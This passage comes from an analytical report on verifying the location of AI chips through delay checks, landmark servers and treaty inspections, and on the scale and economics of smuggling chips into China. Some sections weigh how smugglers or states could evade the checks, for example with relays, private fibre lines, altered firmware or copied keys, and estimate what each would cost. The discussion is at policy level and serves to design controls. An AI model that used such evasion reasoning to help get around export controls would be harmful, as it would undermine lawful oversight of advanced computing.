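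Wasil and colleagues would combine tracking with satellite images and inspections of chip factories to make sure new chips have the feature. They also suggest that tracking could reveal roughly where a concealed data centre is. This would work only if the chips inside responded, which a competent state would prevent. They present their list as a first step, not a systematic review.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure location checks on chips are at least two years away, but they think physical inspection is technically possible now, if governments will accept it. States would declare their data centres and keep a registry of chips, inspectors would count a random sample, and cameras would monitor for chips leaving.

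Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips. Scher and Thiergart also expect that a state will increasingly be able to spread its chips across small sites and still use them together to train a model. A search might succeed if it only had to find sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they don't think a treaty should depend on one.

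Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic about treaties in general. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their optimism depends very little on location checks, which they describe briefly as one available component. They rely more on purpose-built monitoring equipment around the chips and on a neutral data centre that both sides have verified.

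Armed forces and intelligence agencies won't want to reveal exactly where their chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest that a less precise check might be easier to accept, but one too coarse to reveal a military site would also fail to detect chips being moved 50 km.

Power use is one of the better ways to look for undeclared data centres. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them need 35 megawatts before cooling, which should stand out to anyone with good data on the electricity grid. If the same chips were split evenly across ten sites, each site would need only 3.5 megawatts and would be much easier to miss. Harack and colleagues think even coarse power data can help reveal undeclared data centres, though a state may regard grid details as a military secret. Wasil and colleagues call the method plausible but unproven, and point out that a state could put the data centre inside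 a power plant.

The studies disagree about how well whistleblowers and interviews would expose a covert programme. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective. The RAND paper calls their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues see severe limits when the stakes are high, since a state can staff a secret site with people it trusts and keep them away from interviewers. These doubts seem justified for a site with a few thousand chips and a small staff.

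Production records are probably the most important complement to a delay check. Suppose a state's factories have made a million chips and its declared data centres hold 960,000. The state has to explain the other 40,000, whether or not anyone can find them. Landmark servers could help confirm the 960,000, but the production total has to come from monitoring the factories. If that total is accurate only to within 2%, about 20,000 chips could go missing unnoticed.

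### Landmarks inside the data centre

Most of these difficulties arise only when the verifier works from outside the data centres. Unlike a smuggler, a treaty party might agree to host landmark servers inside them, which would make the check far stronger.

Such an agreement could also allow short-range radio tags, which work over distances of up to about 100 metres. IAPS set them aside because somebody would have to install equipment in each data centre beforehand, but made an exception for cases where parties had already agreed to use such systems universally. However, a tag proves only its own location unless it is securely attached to the chip.

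If a landmark server is in the building, the challenge can travel over a short dedicated cable. A hundred metres of fibre adds one microsecond to the RTT, and the cable avoids internet detours and queues in a provider's network. This leaves almost the whole half-millisecond for processing.

The server can also challenge the chip every few seconds, using the cryptographic "liveness pings" that Harack and colleagues describe. A lorry might take an hour to carry a chip 50 km, so the server would detect the missed replies long before the chip could be running at the hidden site.

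A treaty can also attach consequences to a failure to respond more directly than an export rule on private buyers can. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that in nuclear non-proliferation, other states can presume that a party refusing to cooperate has something to hide. An AI treaty could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself. The verifier could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site and perhaps demand that the state pause the chips there.

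Copied keys remain a problem even at this range, since a small computer in the rack could answer for a chip that had been removed. Harack and colleagues suggest monitoring the supply chain and installing the hardware in front of inspectors, so that the state can't copy the keys beforehand. After that, frequent pings would leave little time to remove a chip and work on it. This could protect new chips, but inspectors can't know what a state has done to chips it has owned for years.

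Both sides would also have to trust the landmark server. The host state would worry that it was a spying device, and the verifier would worry that the host had tampered with it. The server has a simple job, so its makers could use older and simpler chips. Harack and colleagues say that inspectors can reliably image some of these chips, but not the latest ones. Cameras and seals could show whether anyone had opened or moved the server. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses seals with unique identifiers on nuclear material, as Wasil and colleagues point out, and the START I treaty allowed continuous monitoring at certain missile facilities.

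There are millions of AI chips in the world, and Harack and colleagues think inspecting them all frequently would be infeasible, even if inspectors can enter the buildings and count them. A landmark server can check every connected chip between visits, so inspectors can concentrate on repairs, chips that don't respond and random samples.

Military data centres would be the hardest to include. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI chips away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors don't see more than they need to. For chips that have to stay secret, they consider letting a state publicly take responsibility for each chip without revealing its location, and account for it in other ways, such as inspections at the other side's request. The verifier then could not use delay checks on those chips.

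## How does the check change the value of a smuggled chip?

A treaty could oblige a state to account for its chips, but a buyer in Shenzhen has no such obligation to the US government. A delay check can therefore help against ordinary smuggling only by making smuggled chips less worthwhile to buy or sell. Whether it does depends mostly on who bears the loss when officials notice that a chip is missing.

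### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch counts a chip with twice an H100's computing power as two H100-equivalents, and estimates the number of physical chips at about 466,000. The median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and the top of the range would be more than half.

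Epoch estimated the total in two ways. The first used indictments and news reports about chips that had gone missing outside China. These allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch reduced to allow for false allegations and then scaled up to allow for undetected cases. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. After adding an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, it got a median of 700,000.

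The two results are close, but they aren't fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Megaspeed and the alleged Super Micro scheme also make up nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing GPUs may not be in China, though. Reuters examined 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals, worth $13.3 billion, and according to Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* they contain no evidence that hardware went there. Epoch's model allows that none of it may have.

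Totals based on documents that name individual chips are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the trade. They are more useful for showing who buys the chips. Most of the institutions have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

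### What do Chinese buyers pay?

The price in China of a server with eight B300s, the best of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has risen more than fivefold in a year. It was about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and about 7 million ($1 million) in April 2026, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Traders told the Financial Times of prices above 8 million yuan in June, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Prices then rose much faster, to more than 15 million yuan in September and at least 17 million on 10 October, according to quotes in 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caijing. By early December resellers were quoting about 22 million yuan ($3 million), according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026),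 which repeats figures from the South China Morning Post.

The premium over the US price is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* gives a price of $3 million or more in Shenzhen, five to six times the US price of $500,000 to $600,000. The South China Morning Post found US listings at $770,000 to $1.2 million, so the Shenzhen price would be 2.5 to four times the US price. Both estimates imply a premium far above the one of about 50% on the earlier B200 server in July 2025, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025) takes from the Financial Times.

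These are mostly asking prices, and many of the people quoting them have no chips. Caijing followed a middleman who heard that the owner of some B300s was staying at a Shenzhen hotel. He found 40 or 50 people waiting there, all of them middlemen, and after two months he had not closed a deal. People in the trade also warned about scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

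Reuters' sources link the shortage to the Super Micro prosecution in March 2026, but demand was also growing fast. The Chinese share of the world's use of AI models, measured in tokens, rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March, according to Morgan Stanley. The price increases therefore can't all come from enforcement, and none of them come from compulsory delay checks, which don't exist yet.

### What makes a smuggled chip worth buying?

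A buyer's gain from a smuggled chip is roughly:

net worth = value of usable computing − purchase price − cost of evasion − expected loss from discovery

The first term covers the chip's whole working life. The last term is the chance that somebody discovers the chip, multiplied by what the buyer would then lose. Each form of cheating changes the terms differently.

| Form of cheating | Usable computing | Cost of evasion | Expected loss from discovery |
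|---|---|---|---|
| Relay answering unsigned pings | Unchanged | Small and mostly fixed | Lower |
| Private line near a border | Unchanged | Fixed monthly rent | Lower |
| Staying offline or not answering | Lower for some buyers | Almost none | Higher, mainly for the seller |
| Altered firmware | Mostly unchanged | High fixed cost to find a flaw, little per chip | Lower until an update or inspection exposes it |
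| Copied keys | A few chips lost in the attempt | Research, plus work on each chip | Lower until somebody notices the copy |

Suppose an H100-class chip costs $30,000 lawfully and sells for $45,000 in China, the 50% premium of mid-2025. Suppose also that its computing is worth $1,500 a month after electricity and staff, or about $2 an hour, which comes to $72,000 over four years. If the buyer has a 5% chance of losing $20,000 through discovery, the expected loss is $1,000. A buyer who spends nothing on evasion then gains $26,000 ($72,000 − $45,000 − $1,000).

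A delay check alone barely reduces the value of a smuggled chip that has already reached its buyer. If the chip never answers the check, officials know that it is missing, but it still does $72,000 worth of computing and the buyer still gains close to $26,000. An operating licence that stopped the chip after 90 days would leave only $4,500 worth of computing, and the buyer would lose $41,500.

Buyers still take some risk. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, as Epoch notes, but many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear US sanctions. Smaller firms seem less worried. Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips to a Shanghai data centre, where a local company had pledged it as security for a $14 million loan, or about $194,000 a chip. The bank presumably expected that the chips would keep working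 and that it could sell them if the company defaulted.

Sellers have more to lose with location checks, because an alarm points to the exporter and distributor who handled the chip. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) gives this as a main reason for the checks. Epoch adds that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals, which makes smuggling easier to detect than to intercept. The chips from those deals are already gone, but the distributor can't safely send more.

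How much this deters a seller depends on the profit. In mid-2025, dealers earned a little over $100,000 on each B200 server, or about $12,500 a chip. A B300 server bought for $550,000 in the US and sold for $3 million in China brings in about $306,000 a chip before freight, bribes and middlemen. If a new shell company and shipping route cost $1 million to set up, a smuggler needed to sell 80 chips to recover the money in 2025 and needs to sell four in December 2026. An alarm after the first large shipment would come too late to make the venture unprofitable, though it could still lead to an arrest.

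### Evasion costs less per chip for a large programme

Some smugglers may still want to fool the check, usually to keep a supply route open. Their cost per chip depends on how many chips share the equipment. At Brass and Aarne's fibre prices, a private line from Gdansk to Kaliningrad would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, whether it serves ten chips or 20,000.

The table compares this with the monthly cost of the chip, which is $625 if a price of $30,000 is written off evenly over four years. That price is close to the average in C4ADS's university purchases. The comparison excludes servers, electricity and staff, and it holds only if the time limit is loose enough for the line to work.

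| Chips sharing the line | Line cost per chip per month | Compared with $625 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $780 to $11,700 | 125% to 1,872% |
| 100 | $78 to $1,170 | 12% to 187% |
| 1,000 | $8 to $117 | 1% to 19% |
| 20,000 | $0.39 to $5.85 | Under 1% |

Even the cheapest line costs more than ten chips. For 1,000 chips it is an ordinary business expense, and for a covert programme with 20,000 it is a very small one. The cost of research into a firmware flaw is also spread over all the chips. If the research cost $5 million, an invented figure, it would add $250 to the cost of each of 20,000 chips but $500,000 to each of ten.

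High prices in China weaken this effect. A B300 bought for $375,000 and written off over four years costs about $7,800 a month, so the cheapest line would add only 10% to that cost for a smuggler with ten of them. Epoch thinks most smuggled chips pass through dealers, so small smugglers might also share a line through a dealer who supplies many of them.

A large programme has no advantage over a small one when the work must be repeated on every chip. If extracting a key took a day and cost $1,000, also an invented figure, it would add about $21 to the monthly cost of each chip, however many the smuggler had. A defence that a covert programme must defeat chip by chip is therefore more useful than one it can defeat with a single purchase.

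Ten missing chips are also easier to pass off as breakdowns than 20,000. A small smuggler may therefore do best by spending nothing on evasion, so the check could burden small operators less than the table suggests.

### Commercial buyers and covert programmes

A commercial buyer often wants to rent the chip out. By April 2026, B300 rentals in China had reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. If that was for a whole server, the buyer needed about 37 months of rent to recover the 7 million yuan purchase price, not counting electricity. A few months without customers, or a fault that nobody could repair, would considerably reduce the buyer's return.

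Nvidia says it gives diverted systems no service or support, a lack that hurts a small company more than a large one. However, the 2025 Tom's Hardware article infers from the number of chips on sale that buyers find help somewhere.

If a commercial buyer lost 40% of the H100-class chip's usable computing by going fully offline, the chip's value would fall from $72,000 to $43,200, and the buyer's gain of $26,000 would become a loss of $2,800. A covert programme might lose only 5%, since it would probably isolate the chips anyway to keep its work secret. It would still gain $22,400. Both percentages are guesses, but the commercial buyer would lose more than the covert programme even if they were somewhat off.

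The commercial buyer can avoid most of that loss by blocking only the landmark servers, unless officials have some other way to spot chips that are online.

The check probably does little to lower a smuggled chip's value through resale. A company that expects to sell its chips after two years will pay more for them now, and a chip on a list of missing serial numbers is hard to sell to a lawful buyer abroad. But Chinese prices are several times higher than US ones, so the company would have little reason to sell abroad. A covert programme that means to use its chips until they fail has even less reason to care about the list.

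### Older chips outside the check

A compulsory check would probably make exempt chips more attractive to smugglers, especially chips already installed abroad when the check took effect. If a smuggler took an exempt H100 from a data centre in Malaysia, the check would not detect the move, because no landmark server would be timing the chip's replies.

If the check added $2,000 to the cost of smuggling a new chip, a buyer would pay at most about $2,000 more for an equally good chip that was exempt from it. Most exempt chips are less capable than new ones. By Epoch's conversion, an A100 is worth a little under a third of an H100, so replacing one H100 takes about three A100s, plus the extra electricity and networking they need. The stock of exempt chips also shrinks as they wear out.

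Buyers already turn to older hardware when the best chips are scarce. A Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that he had no B300s to sell or rent and that the H200, H100 and A100 were the best he could offer. Dagens PS's *Förbjudna Nvidia-chip säljs dyrt på svarta marknaden* reports that Chinese firms also buy modified gaming processors. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in the first half of 2026. The act wouldn't cover a card that Nvidia doesn't market for data centres.

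The most worrying exempt chips may be new ones. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that sellers outside China were offering thousands of B300s in late November. The chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies, a practice the new US rule on remote access now restricts. Lawful buyers in the US and elsewhere may take most of them, but a smuggler can offer to pay several times as much. If the chips disappear before a checking rule covers them, the rule won't help to find them.

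### Renting, licensed sales and Chinese chips

The buyer's alternatives also limit what he will pay for a smuggled chip. Until November 2026 the obvious alternative was to rent chips abroad, which a delay check can't detect.

In late November a B300 in the US rented for $7.19 an hour, or about $57.50 for a server of eight. At that rate, the $3 million that a smuggled server now costs would pay for about six years of continuous rental. A company that could rent would have little reason to buy on the black market, unless it had to keep its data or its work hidden.

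The November rule closed much of this route. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, and it adds up the capacity of linked data centres so that an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster. The Vanguard USA reports that operators already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. Chinese companies can still rent amounts below the threshold, and an operator who hides his customers' ownership may be able to rent them more.

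As one would expect, B300 rents in the US fell about 7% between October and late November, while the price of a B300 server in China kept rising. A rule against renting cuts the computing available to Chinese companies, but it also makes a smuggled chip more valuable, which increases the reward for smuggling. Better location checks would be more useful after such a rule than before it.

Licensed sales, by contrast, reduce demand for smuggled chips. When the US said in July 2025 that it would license Nvidia's H20 for China, black-market trade slowed, according to the Financial Times. The same could happen on a larger scale with the H200. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is more than Epoch's median estimate of all the chips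 smuggled in two years, though the approved chips may differ in quality from the smuggled ones.

Approvals don't always lead to deliveries. In April the two governments still disagreed on conditions, and no H200s had arrived. The US also takes 25% of the sales, and Beijing is reportedly reluctant to let companies buy, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). To use licensed chips, a covert programme would have to give a name and address on the application, presumably those of another party.

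A Chinese programme could also use Chinese chips, which no American check covers. The investor Stephen Wu says in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* that companies make up for weaker chips by using more of them. This takes more power and money, but he thinks they can afford it because electricity is cheap and the state subsidises the chips. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. As Chinese chips improve, the highest price buyers will pay for a smuggled Nvidia chip should fall.

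### Is it enough to raise smugglers' costs?

IAPS argues that a check can be useful without being impossible to evade, as long as it makes evading export controls more costly. This claim is modest because IAPS also expects officials to investigate and punish violations. Some supporters of the checks think higher costs are enough on their own, which is much harder to defend.

Higher prices reduce the number of chips that a buyer with a fixed budget can get. A covert programme with $5 billion to spend on the black market could buy roughly 70,000 B300s at the late-2025 price of 4 million yuan (about $570,000) a server. At $3 million a server, it could buy about 13,000, over 80% fewer, even if nobody ever discovered the programme, and it might not find that many for sale.

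But a state can run its own smuggling operation and avoid the dealers' markup. If it paid the US price of $550,000 per server and spent another $550,000 getting each one into China, the same $5 billion would buy about 36,000 chips. A desperate company will pay the Shenzhen price, but a well-organised programme would probably not have to pay as much.

Higher prices also attract smugglers. If enforcement halved the number of chips smuggled but the gross profit on each rose from $12,500 to $306,000, total gross profit would be about 12 times as high. Even before the recent price increases, CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS's annual enforcement budget was $55 million.

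There must be a price at which buyers give up. A Shenzhen dealer quoted in The Insider's *WP*, which summarises a Washington Post report, said that tighter supply raises prices but that demand becomes very low beyond a certain point. In the example of the H100-class chip, the buyer gives up when the price rises by more than $26,000, but a delay check alone may add far less than that.

Suppose each shipment carries 100 chips, a new route costs $1 million to set up, and each shipment has a 10% chance of leading officials to close the route. A route then lasts ten shipments on average, so setting it up costs $1,000 a chip. If delay checks raised the chance of closure to 30%, a route would last about 3.3 shipments and the cost would rise to $3,000 a chip. The extra $2,000 would be a burden on a dealer who makes $12,500 but would hardly affect one who makes $306,000.

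The same check could have a much larger effect on the number of chips smuggled. If smugglers can find only 20 distributors who are willing and able to supply them, those routes will deliver 20,000 chips at the lower rate before they close, and about 6,700 at the higher one. The check closes routes that smugglers can't easily replace, and a higher price doesn't reopen them.

Some evidence suggests that there are fewer smuggling routes than people who want to use them. Caijing found restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners trying to get into the B300 trade, nearly all of them as middlemen. One trader told the New York Post that the existing supply could run out within two or three months and that more would then be very hard to bring in. Traders with stock to sell have reason to say this, and nobody has published an estimate of how many chips reached China in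 2026. Without one, it is unclear whether closing routes has sharply reduced the number of chips getting through or has mostly made buyers pay smugglers more for the same chips.
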